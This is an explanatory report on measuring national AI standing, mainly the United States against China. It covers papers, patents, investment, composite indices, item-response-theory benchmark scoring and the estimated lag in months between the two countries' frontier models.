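# Judging whether a country is falling behind in AI

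## What does it mean to say that a country is ahead or behind in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human intelligence, such as translating a letter, writing a computer program or reading an X-ray. Governments, researchers and journalists compare countries by how well they build this software and how widely they use it. Most compare the United States with China, the two countries whose developers release the most leading systems, but the same methods work for any country.

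Assessments of how far China is behind in AI vary a good deal. In October 2026, China Daily reported that the best Chinese systems trailed the best American ones by around 3%, the smallest margin on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Ahmed wrote that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). The first gap is a percentage and the second is a length of time, so the two claims may not conflict. To work out whether they do, we need to define a few terms.

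### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that its developers have trained on very large amounts of text, images or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. A frontier model is therefore one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and it stops being one once enough better models appear.

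Testers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every model attempts. One benchmark that the US government uses consists of 285 hard computer-hacking puzzles.

Compute is the computing power available to train and run models, which in practice means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Analysts often measure it as an equivalent number of H100s, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

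An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output. Anyone with suitable hardware, in any country, can download such a model and run it. Other developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model.

### What a claim about "behind" leaves open

Nobody can check a claim that a country is behind in AI until the speaker specifies behind whom, at what, by which measure, and for what purpose.

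Whether a country is behind depends on which countries it is compared with. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from a Stanford University institute, lists five notable models for South Korea in 2025, compared with 50 for the United States, 30 for China, and one each for France, Canada and the United Kingdom. By this measure, South Korea is far behind two countries and well ahead of several rich ones. The comparison also depends on how models are assigned to countries. Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a single model can count for several countries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the Gemini models of Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Whether Britain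 is at the frontier or far behind it depends partly on whether that laboratory's models are counted as British.

How far behind a country appears can vary by months depending on the measure. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its report, V4 did about as well as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which are not public, it did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

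People who say a country is ahead or behind in AI most often leave out the purpose of the comparison. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has argued that American firms can slow their own development only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know how many months apart the countries' frontier models are. A company choosing a model may also care about price. CAISI also found that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, so a buyer who does not need the very best may reasonably prefer the model that trails.

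### The five things people compare

Comparisons of countries in AI nearly always concern inputs, research output, frontier models, civilian use or military use.

Inputs are what a country puts into AI, chiefly compute, researchers and money. They are hard to add up. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) counts three forms of computing capacity separately because a national supercomputer is not equivalent to a private cluster for training models. Other inputs matter less than they seem to. Qian argues that electricity cannot make up for China's lack of advanced chips, though some commentators take the country's electricity generation, about twice that of the United States, as a sign that it will win.

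Research output means papers, citations and patents. Frontier models are the most advanced AI systems, which analysts compare on benchmarks or count. Civilian use is the share of people and firms that use AI in daily life and work. Military use is what armed forces do with AI. Military integration, the point at which units have a technology in the field, train with it and use it routinely, is hard to judge because outsiders can seldom observe it.

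No country leads on all of these measures. By Stanford HAI's count, China is ahead in the volume of AI papers, in citations and in patent grants, and the United States is ahead in notable models and data centres. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first in civilian use, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI, and the United States 21st, with 31.3%.

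A country can be ahead in AI research and behind in models partly because different people do the work. Companies built more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues note. A country with excellent universities but no very rich technology company can therefore publish many papers and have no frontier model.

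A country does not have to build AI models to use them. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) relates national AI use to "exposure", an estimate of how much of a country's work AI could affect, which rises with the country's income and its share of white-collar jobs. In Microsoft's data, a rise of 0.10 in the exposure score goes with about 203 more users per 1,000 working-age people. This correlation across countries does not prove that office work causes adoption, but it suggests that a rich country with many office workers can rank near the top in AI use with models that others trained.

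Rankings also depend on whether they adjust for population. Large countries tend to lead on totals, but Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, and South Korea has the most AI patents per head.

Countries also put their effort into different contests. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, on adoption and on building AI into cars, phones and robots. They do so partly because of government policy and partly because American export controls deny them many of the best chips. Analysts at the bank JPMorganChase say the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that scale, adoption and physical machines will matter more. Who is "behind" overall depends on which bet turns out to be right, and nobody knows that yet.

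Attempts to combine measures like these five into one score tend to disappoint, as Daniels and Chang (2021) explain in *National Power After AI*. Scholars have looked for an objective measure of national power for generations, in dozens of books and hundreds of articles, but the measures have generally performed poorly outside the cases that inspired them. In 1938 Japan had roughly half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet it built a navy that challenged the Americans in wartime. Daniels and Chang conclude that power depends on the contest (an army that is good at high-intensity war may be bad at fighting insurgents), so analysts should examine each competition separately.

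AI capability is narrower than power, and a model's score on a fixed set of tasks can be measured. The difficulty returns when someone uses that score to judge the country as a whole.

### Level gap, lag and trend

Two analysts can agree on all four points, compare the same frontier models on the same scale, and still describe the distance differently.

A level gap is the difference in score on a given date. CAISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about twelve times V4's odds of solving any one task.

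A capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. CAISI estimated V4's lag at about eight months. This estimate concerns publicly released models, and companies may have stronger models that they have not released.

The trend is the direction in which the gap or the lag is moving. It needs separate treatment because the two can move differently. Imagine a follower that always reaches any given score seven months after the leader. (The number is realistic: Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.) At any moment, the follower is short by whatever the leader has gained in the last seven months, so:

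level gap = leader's gain per year × lag in years

Suppose a country is seven months behind a leader that gains 15 points a year. The gap is then 15 × 7/12, or 8.75 points. If the leader speeds up to 25 points a year, the gap widens for the next seven months because the follower is still gaining only 15 points a year. After that the follower also gains 25 points a year, and the gap settles at 25 × 7/12, or about 14.6 points. The lag is seven months throughout, so the country is keeping pace if the gap is measured in months but has fallen further behind if it is measured in points.

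A journalist looking only at scores could just as easily miss a shrinking lag. If the follower had held the gap at 8.75 points while the leader sped up to 25 points a year, its lag would have shrunk to 8.75 ÷ 25 of a year, or a little over four months.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. It estimates that the score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lag equals a gap of about 8 points; at half that pace, it would equal about 4. A country that kept the same lag through the acceleration would have seen its deficit in points almost double.

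Real models do not follow the formula exactly, because capabilities improve in jumps as new models are released. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, a four-month lag would mean a gap of less than 5 points. Either the frontier was advancing faster than its trend or the timing of releases distorted the comparison, so estimating one figure from the other would have given the wrong answer.

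Rankings can also cause confusion because they hold only for their date. A model can drop when competitors release new ones, even if it hasn't changed. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the list of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reported that it was ninth by mid-September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models by then.

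### Who makes these judgements

Much of the data comes from research institutes that compile statistics. Of these, people arguing about the United States and China quote Stanford HAI and Epoch AI most often. Stanford HAI lists its intended readers as policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public, an audience wide enough to explain why its index covers so many subjects.

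Government test centres run the models themselves. CAISI's staff want to know what a foreign model can do, at what cost, and how far it is from the American frontier. They work for one of the two countries being compared, so it matters that they committed to their benchmarks before seeing the results.

Intelligence agencies want early warning of threats. In June 2026 leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that the world was only months away from AI models that would dramatically accelerate cyber threats. Axios, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), called China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. For a defender, a rival's lag in months is roughly the time left to repair systems before the rival has the same tools. Military planners ask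 more broadly how two forces would fare against each other over many years. Daniels and Chang drew on a 2016 summer study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that made such comparisons.

Think tanks mostly use the comparisons to argue about policy. For example, Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a US House committee that China was running several AI races, which bears on what Congress should fund or restrict.

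Firms judge countries for commercial reasons, and some are judging their own products. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made its V4 model look about two months behind, though DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months in its technical paper. JPMorganChase compared the two countries on seven dimensions for companies, on the theory that a firm's competitiveness increasingly depends on which country leads. Microsoft, which sells AI, ranks countries by how many of their people use it.

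## What do counts of papers, patents, researchers and money show?

Papers, patents, researchers and money are fairly easy to count, so they fill most statistical comparisons of countries in AI. Each count depends on what qualifies as AI and which country gets the credit. Most of the figures here come from Stanford HAI's 2026 report, which is a safer source for them than the news. The Next Web (2026) gave China's share of AI publications as 23.2% and its share of patents as 69.7%, but the report's figures are 17.8% and 74.2%, which CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) also gives.

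### Papers and citations

Stanford HAI's staff count AI papers using OpenAlex, an open database of more than 260 million research publications. They run a classifier (a program that sorts texts by topic) over the titles and abstracts of the computer science papers to find those about AI. For 2024 they found about 258,000. As with models, a paper counts once for each country with an author on it.

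By this count, China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. Few people would conclude from these shares that India is ahead of the United States in AI, so China's lead in volume should be interpreted just as cautiously.

OpenAlex also had no country for 39.3% of the papers. Stanford HAI thinks this share jumped probably because the database's coverage changed. The unassigned share is nearly four times China's lead over the United States, which is 10.5 percentage points. The American share fell by 3 points in the year of the jump, and part of that fall may be American papers that were no longer assigned a country. But Stanford HAI counts only English-language papers, which understates China's output by leaving out research published in Chinese.

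Citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, give a rough idea of influence. Chinese papers received 20.6% of AI citations in 2024, European papers 19.5% and American papers 12.6%. China's share of citations is about 1.2 times its share of papers, and the American share is about 1.7 times. The average American paper seems to be cited more often than the average Chinese one, but these ratios are approximate because two in five papers have no country recorded.

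A bigger problem for judging frontier models is that most of these papers are on other topics. The classifier marked about 34,000 of the 258,000 as being about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Much of the rest covers older fields such as computer vision and pattern recognition. The companies that build the strongest models have also become more secretive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest models. Companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, while their share of notable models kept growing. Paper counts will therefore understate the strength of a country whose best researchers work at such companies.

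The annual list of the 100 most-cited papers is a better guide to important research than the totals. Its compilers take the year's 150 most-cited papers from OpenAlex, consult two other citation databases and cut the list to 100 by hand. The United States fell from 64 papers in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China rose from 33 to 41. Forecasters have long projected that China would pass the United States on cited papers, and on this list it is close to doing so.

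Whether China already ranks first depends on how Hong Kong's papers are counted. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. Including them would bring China's total to between 41 and 56, depending on how many also had a mainland author. China would rank first with any total above 46.

National credit is imprecise because many of the papers are international. The ten leading places on the 2024 list share 155 credits for 100 papers. Staff assign each organisation to the country of its headquarters, so a paper from an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as American. The 2024 list isn't final, since its papers are still collecting citations.

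### Patents

China's lead is far larger in patents. Patent offices around the world granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024, up from fewer than 4,000 in 2010. China accounted for 74.2% of the 2024 total and the United States for 12.1%, down from 42.8% in 2015.

Stanford HAI assigns each patent to the country whose office first granted it, so the figures show where inventors first obtained protection, not where they live. If an American company first patents an invention in China, the patent counts as Chinese. China's total therefore partly reflects how attractive its market is and how readily its office grants patents. Standards differ between offices, and *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, reports that applicants also file under 10% of Chinese applications abroad. For most Chinese patents, then, no foreign examiner has checked whether the invention deserves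 one.

Analysts try to adjust patent counts for quality using forward citations, the references that newer patents make to an older one. Patents granted by the United States between 2010 and 2024 received 51.9% of all forward citations to AI patents, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. This comparison favours the country that was ahead earlier, because older patents have had more time to be cited. Inventors everywhere also tend to cite patents from their own country, and researchers have questioned how well citations track technical importance.

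A second test, by Stanford HAI, allows for recent patents having had less time to be cited. It estimates that about 19% of American AI patents remain uncited ten years after publication, against 44% of Chinese ones. Differences in citation habits could explain some of this gap, but the evidence still suggests that a typical Chinese AI patent matters less than a typical American one, and that China's sixfold lead in volume greatly overstates any lead in invention.

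### Private investment

The United States leads just as strongly in private investment. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. Stanford HAI takes these numbers from Quid, a data company that tracks financing such as venture capital for AI firms that have raised more than $1.5 million.

Quid's figures leave out Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-run funds that invest for profit and to advance the government's strategic aims. Researchers estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including about $184 billion in AI companies. Spread evenly over those 24 years, the AI investment comes to less than $8 billion a year. Adding that to China's private total for 2025 would still leave the United States ahead by about 14 to 1. But the money almost certainly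 did not arrive evenly, and no annual figure is available, so the true ratio could be much smaller.

A comparison over a longer period shows more clearly how much the omission matters. From 2013 to 2025, private investment totaled $757 billion in the United States and $132 billion in China, a ratio of almost 6 to 1. Adding the $184 billion of guidance money to China's total lowers the ratio to 2.4 to 1. The periods don't match exactly and the calculation leaves out American public money, but 23 to 1 is clearly the wrong ratio to rely on.

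Quid's private investment figures also exclude what companies spend from their own funds. Google reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, much more than any start-up raised. The figures omit the same kind of spending on AI by Chinese technology companies.

A few very large deals account for much of the annual total of private AI investment. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was more than three times the private AI investment in all of China that year. Investment figures mostly reflect investors' expectations, some of which will turn out to be wrong.

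### Notable models

Counting models seems closer to what people mean by being ahead. Epoch AI's staff choose the models in the 2025 count (50 American, 30 Chinese) by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance or a high number of citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census.

The list counts each model once, whether it is the best in the world or a small model with an interesting design. OpenAI produced 19 of the 50 American models and LG produced four of South Korea's five, so one company that releases many versions can noticeably raise its country's total.

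The list also changes after publication, which makes trends hard to read. The Next Web reported that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before and that the American count had also grown, but Stanford HAI's own report says that releases fell in every major region. The two accounts probably conflict because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. A journalist who compares this year's count with the one published last year is using two versions of the list, and will tend to see growth that didn't happen.

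### Researchers

The talent figures come from Zeki, a company that identifies people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. It lists 658,000 such people, about a third of them in the United States. The list excludes China, so it cannot show whether China or the United States has more.

Counts of researchers can give some indication of where people are moving. Zeki's data show that the net flow of AI researchers and developers to the United States, meaning arrivals minus departures, has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. People leaving may account for some of the drop, though the United States still gains more people than it loses. Part of the recent fall may also be a delay in the data, because Zeki assumes that people who haven't updated their online profiles have stayed put.

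Researchers already in a country may stay even when fewer new ones arrive. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. But they were recruited years ago, so their staying shows little about where today's graduates will go. If the drop in arrivals lasts, it will take several years to have much effect on the number of experienced researchers in the country.

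### Combining the counts into one score

China is far ahead on patents, and the United States is far ahead on investment. A composite index combines measures like these into a single score. Whoever makes one has to choose the indicators, convert them to a common scale (normalise them), decide how much weight to give each, and add them up.

A small example shows how much these choices matter. An index could score six of the indicators above by dividing 100 points for each between the United States and China in proportion to their values. On notable models, the United States would get 50 ÷ (50 + 30) × 100 = 62.5 points and China would get 37.5.

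| Indicator | United States | China | US points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.29% | 17.76% | 29.1 |
| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 38.0 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.06% | 74.24% | 14.0 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 52.9 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 62.5 |
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 95.8 |
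| **Average** | | | **48.7** |

China leads narrowly, by 51.3 to 48.7. If we drop patents as a poor measure of invention, the United States leads by 55.7 to 44.3. The United States also leads if we drop only publications (52.6) or only citations (50.9). If we drop only private investment, China leads easily and the American score falls to 39.3.

Changing the weights can change which country leads, even if we keep all six indicators. With equal weights, patents count for 16.7% of the total. If we reduce that to 13.6% and share the difference among the other five, the two countries tie. There is no principled way to choose between 16.7% and 13.6%.

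Replacing an indicator with a better one also changes the average. The American average rises to 57.0 if we use forward citations to patents instead of patents granted. It falls to 44.5 if we keep patents granted but use investment since 2013 with the guidance funds included. Both replacements are reasonable given the problems described above, but they favour different countries.

The result also depends on how the indicators are scaled. A common method gives 100 to the highest value and 0 to the lowest. With only two countries, the one ahead on an indicator scores 100 and the other scores 0, however small the lead. Each country is ahead on three of the six indicators here, so the result is an exact tie.

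### The published indices

Professional indices use many more countries and indicators, but the people who make them face the same choices. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain how Stanford HAI's index works. They compare 36 countries on 42 indicators, which they group into eight "pillars" such as research and development, economy, education and infrastructure. They scale each indicator like this:

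score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* calculates each pillar's score as a weighted average of its indicators, and the overall score as a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of the team each rated the importance of every pillar and indicator from 0 to 10, and the tool bases its weights on the median ratings. The team acknowledges that the weights are a judgement, and visitors can change them with sliders.

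For 2023 the tool gave the United States 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. In the latest scores, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, the United States has 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59. A country's score can fall while its AI activity grows, because each indicator is scaled to the leading country. In 2025 private AI investment rose by 32% in China and by 160% in the United States. If the lowest country invests next to nothing, those growth rates cut China's score on that indicator from about 8.5 to 4.3. Stanford HAI also released a revised version, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025), so some of the change since 2023 may come from the method.

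Several of the 42 indicators are only distantly related to how good a country is at AI. One counts mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, and another measures how much people discuss AI on social media. The education pillar counts AI degree programmes taught in English, which puts countries that teach in other languages at a disadvantage. When a country has no data for an indicator, the tool assigns it the median value for all countries.

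None of the indicators measures what a country's models can do. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on the ranking that Stanford HAI uses, although the United States scored 78.60 on the indicators and China 36.95.

The British news company Tortoise Media publishes a rival, the Global AI Index, which ranks 83 countries on 122 indicators of implementation, innovation and investment. Fattorini and colleagues criticise it for including measures that are not specific to AI, such as total public spending on research and development. They were promoting their own tool, but the criticism is fair, because a large scientific budget will raise a country's score even if little of the money goes to AI. They also note that the data behind the index are not all public, so it is hard for outsiders to repeat the calculation.

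Two other well-known indices cover a wider range of technologies and reach opposite conclusions. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, compares 25 countries in five sectors. Its main author, Eric Rosenbach, is a former chief of staff of the US Department of Defense. According to Chronicle India's summary, the index gives semiconductors a weight of 35%, AI 25%, biotechnology 20%, space 15% and quantum technology 5%. The United States leads in all five sectors, so it would rank first under any sector weights. Its first place depends instead on how the index scores countries within each sector.

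*US still ahead of China in tech race*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, notes that the index gives considerable weight to public and private funding, where the US has an advantage that trackers of research output do not capture.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, ranks countries in its Critical Technology Tracker by their share of the 10% most-cited papers in each field. In the 2025 edition, China leads in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States in the other eight, according to the University of Utah's *Global tech landscape shifts in ASPI's 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* (2025).

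In the same year, the Belfer Center's index had the United States ahead in every sector and ASPI's had China ahead in nearly 90% of technologies. The two are compatible, because ASPI measures influential research and the Belfer Center gives heavy weight to funding. Research can be an early sign of where a country's industry is heading, though a lead in research may never result in products if nobody pays to develop them. ASPI's list is more useful for deciding where to look for scientific partners. The Belfer index is better for judging which country's companies can afford to build the next generation of products, provided its funding figures do not miss the same state money that Quid's do.

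## How is the distance between two countries' best models turned into months?

The lags that people quote for China come from tests of AI models. Analysts combine each model's results on many benchmarks into one ability score, then plot the leading country's best scores against the models' release dates. The lag is the time since the leading country reached the score that the follower has today.

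Separate benchmark scores can show that one country's model is behind another's, but not by how many months. CAISI (2025) compared Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, with several American models on eight benchmarks. Kimi beat Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model released six months earlier, on three of the eight and lost on the other five. It solved 93.1% of one set of competition mathematics problems, against 82.2% for Opus 4, but 40.0% of one set of hacking tasks, against 46.9%. CAISI concluded that Kimi lagged the leading American models.

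### Putting many tests on one scale

Item response theory is a statistical method from exam scoring that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is, both on the same scale. In AI evaluation the models are the test-takers and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

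p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

If ability (θ) equals difficulty (δ), the model has a 50% chance of success. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the passes and failures in the data. Suppose model A takes only a hard test and model B takes only an easy one, and each solves 80% of the tasks. Their averages are equal, which is misleading. Now suppose B also takes the hard test and solves 50% of it. On that test A's odds are 4 to 1 and B's are 1 to 1, so A is ahead by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 units. B's odds on the easy test are 4 to 1, so A's should be 16 to 1. A would probably solve about 94% of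 the easy test, though it never took it. (This treats all the tasks in a test as equally hard. The real method estimates a difficulty for each one.)

The method therefore works even when some results are missing, as they usually are. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of its 285 hacking puzzles and used the fitted model to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set.

The main assumption is that a single number describes a model's ability. If A's odds of success are four times B's on one task, they should be four times B's on every task, whether it involves chemistry or code. Real models' strengths vary more across tasks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing, for which the standard methods were designed. A school exam might have thousands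 of pupils and a few dozen questions, whereas CAISI had 35 models and many hundreds of tasks, and several of the models were successive versions from the same company. The ability scores are therefore useful summaries, but their error bars probably understate the uncertainty.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The best-documented example is CAISI's evaluation of V4, published in May 2026. CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Its staff had fixed the set in advance, so they could not pick the benchmarks on which V4 did badly. Two were held out, meaning their tasks were not public and a developer was unlikely to have trained a model on them. These were PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and a private set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

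Staff ran V4 on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. They checked their setup by reproducing the company's reported score on one science benchmark. They also gave every model the same software for multi-step tasks and the same limits on how much text it could process.

In the statistical fit each domain had equal weight, and so did each benchmark within a domain. Applied to the nine benchmarks, that rule gives these weights:

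| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 20% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 10% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 44% | 10% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 10% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 10% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 46% | 20% |
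| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% | 6.7% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 6.7% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 6.7% |

V4 was more than 30 percentage points behind on three benchmarks and within seven points on the other six. Those three have half of the total weight because two of them are each the only benchmark in their domain. If every benchmark counted equally, the three would have a third of the weight, and V4 would look closer to the frontier. The measured gap therefore depends partly on the choice to weight by domain, which is sensible because three similar mathematics tests would otherwise dominate the result.

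CAISI converts the fitted abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so the ratio of their odds is:

10^(460 ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

A 200-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3.16. CAISI rounds this to 3, which gave the earlier figure of about twelve times. With the exact factor, if V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

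The gap in success rates depends on how hard the task is. GPT-5.5 should solve 61% of the tasks that V4 solves 10% of the time, and 99% of those that V4 solves 90% of the time. On a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks that V4 solves 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, V4 would score 50% and GPT-5.5 about 85%. That 35-point gap is close to the real gaps on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles. But it is much larger than the gaps on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, where V4 was only five to seven points behind even though neither model was near the maximum. V4 is closer to GPT-5.5 in some kinds of work than in others, and a single ability score averages over these differences.

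Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the gap between them is about 40 points, and the odds ratio could range from about 11 to 18.

CAISI measured V4's lag by the age of the American model with roughly the same ability, the eight-month-old GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched two-month-old models, including Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's scale, though, Opus 4.6 scored 999, which means its odds of solving a given task were about three times V4's.

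### From a score to a date

The date when the leader had the follower's score is not easy to find, because the leader's best score jumps when a new model comes out instead of rising a little every day. There is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as the Chinese one.

Epoch AI's published Capabilities Index scores can serve as an example. The index also uses item response theory, but on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Qian notes that some people in AI consider the index the most reliable single measure of progress.

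According to the September 2026 data from Epoch AI, V4 scored 149.24 when it came out on 24 April 2026. Two American models are on either side of it:

- o3-pro, at 147.51, came out on 10 June 2025, 10.4 months before V4.
- GPT-5, at 150.00, came out on 7 August 2025, 8.5 months before V4.

V4 was better than o3-pro and slightly worse than GPT-5, so its lag is between 8.5 and 10.4 months. Drawing a straight line between the two American models gives a single estimate of 9.1 months.

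Testers sometimes report only that a model falls between two others. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 narrow hacking tests and placed V4 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in August and November 2025.

The alternative is to fit a line through all of the leader's record-setting models and find the date when it reaches the other country's score. Epoch AI's trend line passes through V4's score in mid-July 2025, which gives a lag of 9.2 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines a "frontier" model as one with a higher ability than every earlier model from its country. It fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. A band around each line shows which other straight lines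 would be consistent with the data.

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines because they do not depend on where two neighbouring models happen to be and they show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But the answer depends on the shape of the curve, and a smooth line hides any sudden change of pace.

The two methods can give quite different answers. Four days before V4 came out, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.00. That is above GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), so China's best model was 5.2 to 6.5 months behind on the day of V4's release. Epoch AI's trend line gives 7.8 months for the same score. The line is higher than the scores American models had reached in the autumn of 2025. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.29 when the trend was at about 152.5.

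The example also shows that a country may not be as far behind as one of its models. V4 was 8.5 to 10.4 months behind, but China was 5.2 to 6.5 months behind when Kimi K2.6 was included. That difference is uncertain, because the two models' error ranges overlap and V4 may be the better model.

Errors in the scores carry over into the lags. At 14 points a year, one point on Epoch AI's scale equals about 26 days of progress. V4's 90% range of 147.46 to 151.23 gives a lag of 7.6 to 10.7 months on the trend line, not counting uncertainty in the line itself. A model's score can also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.35 in May 2026 to 161.71 in September, a difference equivalent to about two months of progress.

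### Epoch AI's record of the lag since 2023

CAISI's figure of eight months is for the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers 2023 to December 2025. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long it had been since the leading American model had the same score or a lower one. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal and averaged the daily lags. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

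In a daily series like this, the lag grows by one day each day until a new Chinese model passes another American one, and then it drops suddenly. On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 144.77 in the September 2026 data, just above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the end of March. China was then 3.3 to 3.8 months behind. Over the next six months Chinese companies released several better models, but none reached the 147.06 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April 2025. By 26 January 2026 the lag had grown to between 9.4 and 9.9 months. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and the lag fell to between 5.7 and 7.6 months.

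The average gap over a long period is more informative than the gap on any one day. A journalist could have reported on 26 January that China was slipping badly and a day later that it was catching up fast, but neither report would have described the underlying trend.

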